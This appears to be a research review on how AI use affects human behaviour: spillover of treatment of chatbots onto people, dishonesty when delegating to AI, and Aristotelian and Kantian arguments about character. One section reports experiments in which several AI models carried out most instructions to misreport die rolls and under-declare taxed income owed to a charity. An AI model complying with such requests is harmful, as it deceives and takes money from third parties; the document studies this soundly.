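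People treat machines worse than they treat each other, as the hypothesis requires. *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), a review that pooled earlier experiments, found that people were significantly less generous and considerate towards artificial partners than human ones. For example, they shared less money and adapted less to the partner's point of view. The difference was medium to large, so a good deal of worse behaviour could carry over. The review also found that people saw artificial partners as less competent than human ones, which fits poorly with the contrast explanation, though users of the latest models may see them differently.

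### Judging a stranger's joke

The small effect mentioned earlier, in which people judged others more harshly after talking to a supposed AI, was measured by ratings of a joke. In two experiments reported in *People judge others more harshly after talking to bots* (Tey, Mazar and colleagues, 2024), participants worked with GPT-4 to write a funny caption for a photograph. Some believed they were working with an AI, others with a person called Alex. After two and a half minutes, each participant rated a caption supposedly written by a stranger called Taylor ("Im bearly full!") on a scale from 1 to 10.

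The AI group rated the caption lower in both experiments. In the second, participants rated it once for Taylor to see and once for the researchers alone. The differences between groups were similar (d = 0.24 and 0.21), so the AI group seems to have thought less of the joke, rather than just being more frank with Taylor.

The messages people had sent to their partners suggest a reason. Participants were more demanding with the "AI" than with "Alex", by about half a standard deviation, and treated it more as a means to an end. They showed it less warmth, made it write more of the captions and wrote fewer themselves, but they were not detectably less polite to it. If anything carried over, it was a demanding attitude, which people can have while still being polite.

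Another 946 people rated the two groups' captions equally funny, so a simple form of the contrast explanation, in which better jokes raised the AI group's standards, does not fit. People in the AI group could still have expected more from an AI and then applied that higher standard to Taylor's caption.

The experiments don't show that being demanding caused the harsher ratings. The researchers assigned the label at random, but participants chose their own tone, and the label could have affected both the tone and the ratings. GPT-4 also received slightly different instructions for the two roles, so that Alex would sound more like a person. Finally, every participant had a partner of some kind, so there was no baseline for the ratings. The "harsh" ratings may have been normal, and joking with Alex may have made people more generous than usual.

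Two and a half minutes is far too short to form a habit. The word "AI" might instead have brought out a habit that people already had, since the researchers included only people who had used conversational AI more than once or twice. If so, the effect should be larger among people with more AI experience, but Tey and colleagues found no sign of this.

They also do not know how long the effect lasts, and suggest that a "cool down" period might help before people evaluate others. A teacher who plans a lesson with an AI assistant and marks essays immediately afterwards is in roughly the situation the experiments tested, but the effect may have worn off if the teacher waits until the next morning.

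### Blaming and praising ChatGPT

An experiment by Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, comes closer to testing the effect of practice, because the researchers told people how to address the AI. They assigned each of 200 Americans who supervised other employees to one of four tones: praise, blame, anger or neutral. Participants had ChatGPT write a public statement for a toy company whose product had made children ill, then asked it twice to improve the statement, using their assigned tone. The blame group told ChatGPT that it should be ashamed of its answers, while the praise group told it to be proud. A second task, about an ethical dilemma at the same company, worked in a similar way.

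Afterwards, participants had five minutes to reply, without using AI, to an email from Jamie, a fictional subordinate who admitted to forgetting an important test before a product went on sale. To catch those who used AI anyway, the researchers hid an instruction in white text to use the word "oblivious", which appeared in 19 replies. Excluding these and others left 151 emails, which two people rated from 1 to 5 without knowing which group each writer had been in.

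| Rating of the email to Jamie | After blaming ChatGPT | After praising ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Negative emotion | 2.21 | 1.38 |
| Hostility | 2.08 | 1.21 |
| Disappointment | 2.78 | 1.61 |

Assuming the two groups were equally large, the difference in negative emotion is a d of about 0.7, almost three times Tey's effect. The emails in the blame group were still fairly mild, with average hostility only about one point above the bottom of the scale.

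The neutral group is the most relevant to everyday use, because users seldom shame or congratulate their assistants. Bernays and colleagues report no significant difference between this group's emails and the blame group's. Blaming ChatGPT may have made people harsher, praising it may have made them kinder, or both may be true. With fewer than 40 emails per group on average, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference from neutral. It therefore gives no good evidence that curt, unemotional instructions do harm.

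Participants may also have carried on with the role the researchers gave them. The blame group had just practised telling someone off for poor work, and their next task was to answer someone who had done poor work. Their tone might not have differed if the email had been an invitation to lunch. If rehearsed hostility were enough, anger should also have carried over, but Bernays and colleagues report differences in the emails only between blame and praise.

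### Cooperation after playing with a bot

The largest experiments concern cooperation. In *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) had 4,171 people play the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by betraying the other. Participants first played ten rounds with a preset program, which the researchers described to some as a bot and to others as a person. They then played ten rounds with a real person.

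People who had played with a "bot" cooperated less with the real person. Harrell and Traeger report that the odds of cooperating were multiplied by 0.48 in the first experiment and 0.74 in the second (the odds ratios). Someone who would otherwise cooperate 60% of the time has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The first ratio would lower those odds to 0.72, a probability of about 42%, and the second would lower them to 1.11, or about 53%.

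The smaller figure is more trustworthy. In the first experiment, participants who had started with a bot were more likely to suspect that their second partner was also a bot, and people may see little point in being kind to a program. Participants also always faced someone from the same experimental condition, so two people who had both just met a selfish bot could make each other less cooperative. In the second experiment, Harrell and Traeger paired people at random. The difference in suspicion disappeared, and the drop in cooperation was smaller.

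People cooperated less with bots than with supposed humans in the first ten rounds, but the later drop remained after Harrell and Traeger adjusted for how each participant had behaved in those rounds. Something other than practice at being selfish therefore seems to have contributed. In the second experiment, participants reported less empathy for a bot than for a person before play began, and this lower empathy statistically accounted for part of the drop. Including it in the analysis moved the ratio from 0.74 to 0.82.

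The partner's strategy affected later cooperation at least as much as its label did. Some programs always cooperated, some always betrayed, some chose at random, and some played tit for tat, which usually means cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move.

| First partner's strategy | Odds ratio for later cooperation, first experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 3.11 | 1.93 |
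| Always cooperated | 1.86 | 1.60 |

These ratios are relative to a partner that chose at random. The partner's strategy had a similar effect whether people thought they were playing a bot or a human. Multiplying the figures from the second experiment gives 1.43 (0.74 × 1.93), so someone who had met a tit-for-tat bot would be more likely to cooperate than someone who had met a "human" who chose at random. But the benefit faded after a few rounds. People who had met a partner that always betrayed them became less cooperative as the second game went on.

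A program that always cooperates, whatever the player does, is the closest equivalent in this game to a compliant assistant. Participants exploited it, and they cooperated with it less and less when they knew it was a bot. But they then treated the next person better than participants who had met a random player did. This is some evidence against the idea that compliance itself makes people treat others worse, although a partner that retaliated seems to have helped at least as much. The comparison is loose, because choosing between two moves is very different from telling an assistant to rewrite a report.

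### Unfairness, generosity and teamwork

People also often receive decisions from AI systems, for example when software allocates shifts or screens job applications. *AI-induced indifference* (Zhang, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) tested whether unfair treatment by an AI changes how people respond to unfairness by others. In four experiments with 2,425 participants, an AI or a human gave each participant a worse deal than someone else got. The participant could then punish a different human who had behaved unfairly, at some cost to themselves.

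| Experiment | Participants | Punished after an unfair AI | Punished after an unfair human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 499 | 11.7% | 18.7% |
| 2a (before ChatGPT) | 401 | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| 2b (after ChatGPT) | 521 | 74.2% | 84.4% |
| 3 | 1,004 | 64.0% | 77.4% |

Punishment was much rarer in the first experiment, perhaps because only the later ones let people reward a fair player at the same time. The gap between the groups was 7 to 13 percentage points throughout. It was about the same a year before ChatGPT's release as a year after, so familiarity with chatbots does not seem to matter much. In the last experiment, the AI allocated people's time, while the second decision concerned something else and had real consequences. This makes it less likely that people were just repeating a response to the same situation.

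Zhang and colleagues found that people blamed the AI less than they blamed a human for the same unfairness, and that this made them less inclined to punish the next wrongdoer. Longoni, one of the researchers, describes this as becoming desensitised to injustice in *After interacting with AI, our behavior toward people changes* (2025). But both groups had been treated unfairly, so being cheated by a human may have made people angrier and keener to punish, while the AI left them much as they were. If so, it would be wrong to call the AI group indifferent.

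A smaller study, *Collaborating with LLM-based Chatbots Can Reduce Prosociality* (Pisch, Undorf and colleagues, 2025), came closer to everyday use by having people work with an assistant. In a laboratory, 158 participants solved a complex language task with help from either a human or a chatbot. They then played dictator games, in which one person decides how to divide money and the other has no say, and took tests meant to reveal attitudes that people may not report openly. Working with the chatbot reduced prosociality, the willingness to help others, but only among women. Pisch and colleagues suggest that the women lost trust in the chatbot's good intentions.

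This result needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it. If half the participants were women, each group had about 40 women, enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.6 standard deviations or larger. Analyzing men and women separately also creates more chances to find a difference by luck. Harrell and Traeger had more than 25 times as many participants and found that gender made no difference to the effect of playing with a bot. But they used a different task, so both results could be right.

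AI may also change how people work together while it is present. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova, 2026) reports two randomised experiments in which exposure to AI affected teams' shared language, what they paid attention to and how cohesive they were. Because the effects appeared with AI of differing quality, the researchers concluded that mere exposure caused them. A change in shared vocabulary is not necessarily harmful, and none of these effects depends on people getting used to giving orders.

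### Machines that seem to have feelings

In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) tested assimilation in five main experiments. In one, 195 people watched a video of a humanoid robot either dancing or doing parkour. Those who saw it dance thought it had more of a mind, and they were somewhat more willing to support giving factory workers meal-replacement shakes instead of meals, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms and tracking warehouse workers with wristbands (d = 0.38). Support was low in both groups, averaging 3.0 on a seven-point scale after the dance video and 2.6 after the parkour video.

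Two other experiments involved choices with real money. In one, 280 people read either that AI could understand emotions or that it could not. They then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose a gift card to receive if they won a draw. In the first group, 65% chose an Amazon card, compared with 52% in the second. In the other experiment, 331 people read about a customer-service assistant and could donate a 25-cent bonus to a fund for the mental health of human staff. About 37% of those who read that the assistant responded to customers' emotions donated, compared with 50% of those who read that it wrote summaries.

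In both experiments, the people who read about emotionally skilled AI also rated humans as slightly less human. On a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a fully developed human), the rating for the average person fell from 83 to 78 in the gift-card experiment. Kim and McGill argue that seeing people as less human led to the participants' choices. In the donation experiment, people may instead have thought staff would have an easier time if the assistant dealt with upset customers, but that would not explain the gift-card result.

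The effect seems to depend on the type of ability an AI has. When 651 people read about one of three medical programs, those who read about a virtual therapist saw humans as slightly less human than those who read about a program that analysed surveys (d = 0.21). Reading about a program that diagnosed illnesses had no such effect. Assimilation may therefore be a greater risk for someone who discusses a divorce with an assistant than for someone who uses it only for spreadsheets.

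The effect reversed in another experiment, in which the dancing robot also had infrared and X-ray vision. People who watched it saw humans as more human than those who watched the same robot do parkour. Kim and McGill call this a contrast effect, because the robot was so unlike a person that it made human qualities stand out. This differs from the contrast explanation above, in which people seem worse beside AI. Current assistants write with apparent sympathy but answer in seconds on almost any subject, so it is hard to predict whether their users would think less or more of people.

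No participant in these five experiments gave an AI an instruction. Assimilation could affect someone who has only seen an advertisement, so the results are better evidence about the effects of how companies present machines than about the effects of habitually directing them.

### A survey from the age of Siri

The main evidence against carryover is about voice assistants. In *Thank You, Siri*, Burton and Gaskin (2019) surveyed and observed 274 people and found no relationship between how politely they treated digital assistants and how politely they treated other people. The researchers had expected to find one, their university, BYU, reported at the time. According to The Salt Lake Tribune's *Yelling at Siri or Alexa doesn’t make you a jerk* (2019), some of the people who were angriest with Siri had some of the highest scores for kindness to children and pets.

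Burton attributed this to people knowing that the consequences differ. Someone who is rude to another person will probably make them angry, while an assistant stays cheerful. Gu and colleagues consider this lack of consequences dangerous because they think it lets bad habits form, while Burton thinks it teaches people that the rules differ.

*Can chatbots teach us how to behave?* also questions whether the way people treat assistants affects their lives. Insulting an assistant hurts nobody directly, so any harm depends largely on whether users then insult real people. Swearing at a car that won't start doesn't seem to have that effect. A chatbot might be different because it imitates human intelligence, but the article says its effect on real-life behaviour is unclear.

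The survey and the newer experiments could disagree because they measured different things. Tey and colleagues tested people within minutes, while Burton and Gaskin asked about people's general behaviour, so a small effect that fades within hours would show up only in the experiment. The outcomes also differed, and neither study found that people become impolite. Tey's participants were no less polite to the AI and later gave a joke a lower mark, which is not rudeness.

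The survey may also have been too small to detect a link. A d of 0.24 corresponds roughly to a correlation of 0.12, and a sample of 274 has only about an even chance of detecting a correlation that weak. The participants were all students, and their reports of their own kindness are probably unreliable, which would make any link harder to find.

The result is also puzzling because courteous people should tend to be courteous to both machines and humans, which would produce a link even if using Siri changes nobody. The lack of a link suggests either that the questionnaire measured manners poorly or that people keep the two settings apart, so that someone might be gentle with strangers and still shout at Siri for ringing the wrong number.

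Finally, the technology has changed. In 2019, a typical request was to set a timer or play a song, and the answer was easy to tell from a colleague's. Gaskin said that more humanlike devices might affect behaviour more. If similarity matters as much as Gu and colleagues think, the old result offers limited reassurance about systems that can hold a conversation for an hour. But Gaskin's study is still the only one of these to compare adults' ordinary manners towards machines with their ordinary manners towards people.

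### Children and voice assistants

Gaskin became interested in the subject because his five-year-old daughter spent hours ordering a smart speaker to tell her jokes. When he asked her to say "please", the speaker had trouble processing her requests. Adults have decades of practice talking to people before they first use a chatbot, but young children are still learning how to ask for things, so the results for adults may not apply to them.

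Hiniker, Wang and colleagues tested 22 children aged five to ten in *Can Conversational Agents Change the Way Children Talk to People?* (2021). An animated character on a tablet, controlled by a hidden researcher, told each child that it sometimes spoke very slowly and that saying "bungo" would speed it up. Every child learned to do this, though eight needed reminders. The children then talked to a second character, a parent and a researcher they had not met, all of whom slowed their speech at some point. Parents tried slowing their speech again at home within about a day.

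| Who spoke slowly | Children who said "bungo" |
|---|---|
| A second character on the tablet | 17 of 22 (77%) |
| A parent, in the laboratory | 13 of 19 (68%) |
| A parent, at home | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| The unfamiliar researcher | 4 of 22 (18%) |

"Bungo" is in effect a one-word order to hurry up, and it worked every time with the first character. Most of the children used it with a parent the same day, which is the strongest sign of direct transfer in any of these studies. They said it matter-of-factly to the tablet, but 11 of the 13 who said it to a parent did so playfully, often laughing. Several parents described it as an inside joke. Two children became frustrated with their parents' slow speech and told them to stop.

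Most children followed the usual rules of conversation with the researcher. They often waited patiently for her to finish (University of Washington, 2021). Some grinned or glanced at a parent, so they had probably noticed her slow speech and decided not to mention it. Even at this age, they seem to have judged who would find a command funny.

The study cannot show that voice assistants make children bossy, and Hiniker and colleagues did not design it to. It lasted one session and had no comparison group. Picking up a made-up word also differs from dropping "please", because the new word doesn't replace an existing habit. The parent had sat in the room during the tablet conversations and then started to talk like the tablet, which could easily have seemed like a game to the child. A child who spends three years giving orders to a speaker might become less playful about it, or might get better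 at telling the difference between talking to a speaker and talking to a person.

Later research supports the idea that children distinguish between machines and people. *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Barreda and colleagues, 2024) compared how American adults and children spoke to an Amazon Alexa speaker and to a person. Overall, participants made more effort when speaking to the device, as people do when they expect a listener to have trouble understanding. Speaking differently to machines could help people keep their habits with machines separate from their habits with people, but the experiment did not test whether talking to Alexa changed how anyone later spoke to people.

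### Which studies test giving orders

Most of these experiments vary whether people have contact with an AI or what the AI is like. Only a few provide evidence about how people address it.

| Study | What differed between people or groups | What participants did with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Bernays and colleagues | Tone towards ChatGPT | Gave instructions in an assigned tone |
| Burton and Gaskin | Existing manners towards voice assistants | Gave instructions in daily life |
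| Hiniker and colleagues | Who the child was speaking to | Learned a one-word command |
| Tey and colleagues | Whether the partner was called an AI | Wrote captions with it, in their own tone |
| Pisch and colleagues | Whether a chatbot or a human helped | Worked on a task with it |
| Harrell and Traeger | The partner's label and strategy | Played a game against it |
| Zhang and colleagues | Whether an AI or a human was unfair | Received its decision |
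| Kim and McGill | How humanlike the AI seemed | Watched it or read about it |

The experiments on sycophancy belong with the studies of contact because Cheng and colleagues varied what the AI told people, not how people addressed it. Being polite to the AI would presumably not have made people any less reluctant to apologise.

Only Bernays and colleagues randomly assigned adults to different ways of giving instructions, and they compared emotional extremes. None of these studies directly tested ordinary orders by having some people type bare commands to an assistant and others make polite requests for the same work, then comparing how the two groups wrote to coworkers.

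## Whether people behave less honestly when they delegate to AI

Someone who is considerate towards colleagues may still deceive strangers if an AI system writes the lie. Suppose a landlord would be ashamed to write that his damp flat is dry. He can still ask an AI assistant to make the advert as attractive as possible and post whatever it writes. If the advert says "warm and dry", he profits from a lie he didn't write or ask for.

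Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* that people often pass up dishonest gains because they don't want to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. A vague instruction makes it easier to take such gains without feeling or looking dishonest. In *Artificial Intelligence promotes dishonesty*, a Max Planck Society press release about the research, Zoe Rahwan says that AI creates "a convenient moral distance between people and their actions". Moral distance is how far removed people feel from the result of their instruction. The landlord would feel closer to the lie if he had told the assistant to write "dry".

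### The die-roll task

Köbis and colleagues measured cheating with a die-roll task. Participants watched ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported, whatever the die had shown. In the classic version, people roll in private, and researchers can only tell that a group has cheated when it reports too many high numbers. Here the rolls appeared on a screen, so the researchers could identify each false report. Everyone saw the same ten rolls, which added up to 35, so an honest participant earned 35 cents and one who reported ten sixes earned 60.

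The stakes were tiny, but earlier research has linked cheating on this task to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive selling.

In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 597 American adults to one of four methods of reporting the rolls, in which they either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple computer program do it.

| Method | What the participant decided | Honest participants |
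|---|---|---|
| Reporting in person | What to report after each roll | 95% |
| Explicit rules | Which number the program should report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Whether the program should learn from honest, partly dishonest or fully dishonest examples | About 50% |
| Goal only | Where to set a seven-point dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

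In a second experiment, with 801 people, delegation was optional. About half of the people given the option chose to delegate, and their honesty rates were nearly the same as in the first experiment.

For the last two percentages, people choosing at random would have seemed honest 14% of the time with the dial, where only one of the seven settings counted as honest, and 33% of the time with the three sets of training examples. But Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern when they measured how much people over-reported instead of sorting them into honest and dishonest, so random choices cannot explain the result.

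The drop in honesty from 95% to 75% surprised the researchers. Participants who wrote explicit rules had to spell out every false number, so vague instructions cannot explain the drop. It may be easier to write a false rule in advance than to misreport a roll just after seeing it.

### Why the dial invited cheating

A later experiment from the same research centre tested whether people cheat with the dial because they can avoid knowing what the program will do. Engelmann, Kirfel and colleagues (2025), in *Framing, not transparency, reduces cheating in algorithmic delegation*, had 788 people set the dial and showed some of them exactly what the program would report at each setting. This preview did not clearly make people more honest. The average setting was 4.3 with the preview and 4.1 without it, although people who had the preview explored more settings and predicted their earnings more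 accurately.

Changing the labels had a much larger effect. When the ends of the dial read "maximize honesty" and "maximize cheating", the average setting fell from 4.8 to 3.6 (a d of nearly 0.6). The share of people choosing the fully honest setting rose from 11% to 30%, and the share choosing the most dishonest setting fell from 31% to 20%.

So people cheated even when they knew what the result would be, but they cheated more when the setting wasn't labeled as cheating. Some may have used the neutral label to avoid admitting to themselves what they were doing. Others may have sincerely thought that a paid experiment with a "maximize profit" setting allowed them to use it. Participants did rate high settings as more permissible under the neutral labels, and they reported little guilt under either set of labels. If many of them were sincere, the 15% honesty rate makes people look more willing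 to do something they consider wrong than they are. But ordinary business goals such as "increase sales" sound just as innocent.

### Who carries out a dishonest order

Because people direct AI assistants in words rather than with dials, Köbis and colleagues had 390 people write instructions for the die-roll task, one set for a human and one for a chatbot. One participant wrote that "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad", according to Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025).

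Participants said they had asked for some cheating in about 25% of the instructions, roughly the same as with explicit rules. Independent readers judged it to be 40%, perhaps because they took hints like this one as requests to cheat. Either figure is probably a better guide to everyday chatbot use than the dial's 85%. The dial may be a better model for an agent that receives only a sales target and chooses its own methods.

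The researchers then gave the instructions to 975 other people and four AI models, without revealing whether they were written for a human or a machine. The human agents earned a bonus for doing what the writer intended, but about half of them refused when the instruction was to cheat as much as possible. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 98% of such instructions, and Llama 3.3 with 79%.

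A second task was closer to real life. Participants earned money by sorting odd and even numbers, then declared their income and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross, so a lie now took money from a charity. The models complied less often than in the first task, but still carried out about 60% of the instructions to declare nothing. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out about 25% to 40% of the fully dishonest instructions.

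More obedient agents can increase the number of lies even when the people giving the orders are no more dishonest. In the die-roll task, 55 of the 390 instructions for the chatbot (14%) asked for full cheating. If agents carry out 95% of such requests, about 13% of all tasks end in full cheating. If they carry out 40%, fewer than 6% do.

Köbis and colleagues also tried adding warnings. GPT-4, the oldest model, mostly stopped cheating after any warning, even a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The other three mostly kept cheating in the die-roll task unless the user's message ended with an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls. A user who wants to cheat won't add such a ban, so a company would have to write one for each type of dishonesty and attach it automatically. All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so current assistants may respond quite differently, though what people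 ask for is less likely to have changed.

### Whether delegating to a person does the same

People also delegate to other people to avoid blame for acting selfishly. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reviews earlier experiments in which people behaved more selfishly when they could delegate a decision to someone else, and others punished them less for it. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* describes an experiment by Hamman and co-authors in which people choosing someone to divide money for them tended to pick whoever would give the least away.

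Participants in the die-roll task did not clearly ask for more cheating from the chatbot than from the human. In the tax task, the difference was small, though large enough to matter to a tax authority. On average, people wanted the chatbot to declare 82.9% of their income and the human to declare 85.0%.

The larger difference is that a human accomplice is hard to find and may refuse or tell someone, while an AI assistant is always available. Köbis and colleagues expect dishonest delegation to increase for this reason, even if people ask for no more dishonesty from machines than from each other. They note, however, that machines may leave more evidence.

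AI may also make people more willing to delegate moral decisions. Hüholt and Szech asked people to choose between two real donations, a mosquito net for one child or vitamin A supplements for seven. Participants could also delegate the choice. In the larger of two experiments, 27.8% delegated when the delegate was an AI, compared with 18.3% when it was another person. Nobody could profit from the choice, so the experiments tested whether people avoid a difficult decision rather than whether they cheat.

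In the first experiment, 44% of those who delegated to the AI said they did so because it would make a better decision, though they knew almost nothing about the AI. Only 19% said they wanted to hand over responsibility. Hüholt and Szech suspect that some people talked themselves into trusting the AI. In the second experiment, people who could delegate to an AI rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real than when it was hypothetical (d = 0.17). People who could delegate only to a human showed no such difference.

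### Who feels responsible, and whom others blame

If moral distance explains the cheating, people should feel less responsible for what an AI does on their orders. In Hüholt and Szech's second experiment, people who delegated felt an average of 0.76 points less responsible on a five-point scale than those who decided for themselves, and the gap was 0.24 points wider with an AI than with a human. But participants chose whether to delegate, and people who feel little responsibility may be more likely to delegate. Köbis and colleagues also asked their participants about guilt and responsibility and found no clear pattern.

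Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, measured the feeling less directly. People tend to underestimate the delay between their own deliberate actions and the results. In the second of two small experiments, participants pressed a key, a computer voice said "left" or "right", and a game character then moved that way to win or lose points. The 47 people in the analysis underestimated the delay between the key press and the voice, but not the delay between the voice and the movement. They seem to have felt that they caused the computer to speak, but not that they caused the character to move.

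On reflection, though, participants mostly said that they had caused the movement when they had chosen its direction, but not when they had only pressed the space bar and the computer had picked a direction at random. This fits the idea that giving specific orders makes people feel more responsible, but participants were also correct to say that they hadn't caused the random movement. The landlord, by contrast, can guess what an "attractive" advert will say. Earlier research with a human follower in place of the computer also found that people had no immediate feeling of having caused the final result, so the lack of this feeling is not specific to machines.

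People might also delegate to escape other people's blame. In *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2021), 149 participants could either let their own answers to some puzzles decide another person's pay or delegate the task. The other person could then reward or punish them. When the result was bad, people who had delegated to a machine received €0.44 more on average than people who had relied on their own work. People who had delegated to a human received €0.10 more, which could be due to chance. The difference between these two amounts could also be due to chance, so the experiment is weak evidence that delegating to a machine avoids more blame than delegating to a human. Participants did not delegate significantly more often to the machine than to a human.

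Other experiments suggest that blaming the machine may not work. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) found that people considered an unfair division of money less acceptable from a machine acting for someone than from a human. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (2026), Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues had 1,801 people imagine a bank team that had made a harmful mistake, such as rejecting loan applicants unfairly. In the three experiments where people imagined being on the team, they took 7 to 10 points more responsibility, on a 100-point scale, when their teammate was an AI than when it was human. The researchers attribute this to people seeing an AI as less free to act otherwise.

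These participants had nothing to lose by accepting responsibility, and nobody had profited from the mistake. Someone who has just received an undeserved bonus has more reason to blame the machine. The participants were also dividing responsibility with a teammate, not giving orders.

### An opportunity or a change in the person

Because participants were randomly assigned, those who set the dial were presumably as honest on arrival as those who reported in person. A few minutes later, the dial group was mostly cheating and the other group was not. Relabelling the dial shifted behaviour back towards honesty. People's characters don't change that fast, so the experiments show what people do when they have an opportunity to cheat.

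More dishonesty in society would not by itself show that individuals had become worse. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) makes a similar distinction in a mathematical model. In the model, delegating to AI changes which moral preferences are advantageous, and so how common they become in a population, without weakening any one person's preferences.

Köbis and colleagues did not test whether people remained less honest after the task, but their tax experiment offers a hint. Each of its 695 participants declared income themselves, instructed a human to declare it and instructed a chatbot to declare it, in random order. If instructing a chatbot had made people noticeably less honest, those who did it first should have declared less afterwards. The researchers found no effect of order, although they could have missed a small one, and a single instruction is weak evidence about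 the effects of months of use. In both the die-roll and the tax task, 74% of participants said they would rather do the task themselves next time, including most of those who had cheated.

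## Whether commanding machines can harm a person's character

Character consists of lasting dispositions, such as patience, kindness or arrogance, that affect what a person does and feels in many different situations. No experiment on AI has lasted long enough to show whether giving orders changes it, so the case for harm rests mainly on a philosophical argument:

1. People's characters form through what they repeatedly do.
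2. Commanding a humanlike machine is similar enough to commanding a person to form the same dispositions.
3. So people who often command humanlike machines in ways that would be bad towards a person make their own characters worse.

Even if the argument succeeds, it applies only to people who give orders badly. Shao and colleagues labelled most conversations with Claude blunt but very few rude, and bluntness is not always a fault. A surgeon who says "scalpel" to a nurse, for example, does nothing wrong. But treating a colleague's time as worthless is usually wrong, and people who use an assistant get daily practice at acting as if nobody's time mattered.

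### Aristotle on practice

In Book II of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle argues that people acquire virtues much as they acquire crafts. They become builders by building and lyre players by playing the lyre, and people who keep playing badly become bad players. In the same way, people become good-tempered or irritable through how they behave when provoked.

Some modern evidence suggests that a new role can change people. Joshua Jackson and colleagues followed young German men who did either military or civilian service after school. Those who did military training were less agreeable afterwards than comparable men who did not, and the difference remained five years later. The men chose their form of service, so the training may not explain all of the difference. Recruits also live in their role all day and mostly take orders, while AI users give orders for a few minutes at a time.

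Character traits may be less general than Aristotle assumed. In the 1920s, Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, and found that cheating on one kind of task only weakly predicted cheating on another. If traits are this narrow, being curt with a chatbot might not make someone curt with people.

Aristotle thought that virtue required more than repetition. A person must also know what they are doing and choose it for its own sake. He describes good-tempered people as getting angry at the right things, with the right people and for the right length of time. By this standard, someone who is patient with a trainee and brisk with a chatbot may simply be showing good judgement.

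### Kant's dog

Immanuel Kant made a related argument in his lectures on ethics. He believed people have direct duties only to rational beings, so a man who shoots his dog when it is too old to work does not wrong the dog. But the man damages his own capacity for sympathy, which he needs to treat people well. Kant thought someone who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". He pointed to William Hogarth's engravings of a boy who begins by tormenting animals and ends as a murderer.

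This argument extends easily to machines because it doesn't require the victim to have moral claims of its own. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, applies it to robots that people treat as companions. She gives the example of parents who stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet, both to protect an expensive toy and to keep the child from learning to kick a cat or another child. Darling thinks that even well-informed adults may not fully distinguish lifelike robots from living things, and suggests that society might one day protect social robots by law, as it protects animals.

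In *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights*, Flattery argues that people have quick moral reactions, such as wincing, to anything that behaves as if it were in pain, and that repeatedly suppressing these reactions may wear them down. This could lead to harm because the same reactions help stop people from hurting each other. People have them even when they know that a robot feels nothing. In workshops that Darling ran, participants played with robotic baby dinosaurs for about 45 minutes, and all of them refused when she then told them to destroy the toys.

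The explanation that people harm their character by suppressing sympathy hardly applies to ordinary orders. An assistant asked to rewrite a paragraph for the fifth time shows no distress, so its user has no sympathy to suppress. It fits better when someone insults a voice assistant that sounds hurt. Any argument that ordinary orders harm character has to rely on Aristotle's idea that people become what they practise.

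The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh has extended Kant's example to include other people. Someone might decide not to torture a robot because of how others would see their character if they did, or out of respect for a person who is attached to the robot, such as a patient it comforts.

### Whether cruelty to a machine reveals a vice

Sparrow (2020), in *Virtue and vice in our relationships with robots*, calls the Kantian reasoning the "cruel habits" argument. He looks for an alternative because researchers disagree sharply about whether acting out cruelty makes people crueller. He thinks the way people treat a robot can show a vice even if it never affects how they treat anyone else, because only a cruel person would enjoy "torturing" one.

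In one of Sparrow's examples, a man owns a white robot butler and a black one. He speaks politely to the white robot, but he orders the black one around brusquely, often swears at it and sometimes beats it. Sparrow suspects that many people will find the man's behavior both racist and wrong, although neither robot feels anything.

In this example, the man's racism shows in how differently he treats the two robots. If he were brusque with both and did nothing worse, there would be much less to object to. Similarly, a terse prompt reveals almost nothing about the person who typed it. A user who makes a chatbot call them "Master", as a few did in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, may reveal rather more.

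Sparrow does not think that kindness to a robot shows virtue in the way that cruelty to one can show vice. He sees nothing admirable in someone who pats a robot dog every day, takes it for walks and gives it treats. He argues partly that good intentions count for less when they are bound to fail. A bungled attempt at murder is nearly as bad as murder, but a hopeless attempt to help is not nearly as good as helping, because choosing a hopeless method casts doubt on the motive. He adds that virtue requires practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for understanding what is good and how to achieve it, and a wise person knows that a robot cannot benefit from kindness. Cruelty does not require this wisdom, so a person can be truly cruel even to something that feels nothing.

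Sparrow allows some exceptions. Wincing when someone kicks a robot dog may show real concern for dogs, and a person who reasonably mistook a robot for a living animal could be truly kind to it.

On this account, saying "please" to an assistant earns no moral credit, but a parent might say it for the benefit of a child who is listening. The asymmetry concerns only what behaviour reveals, and Sparrow does not deny that people could become kinder by practising on a robot. If practice forms character at all, it should instil good manners as well as bad ones, just as playing the lyre produces both good and bad players.

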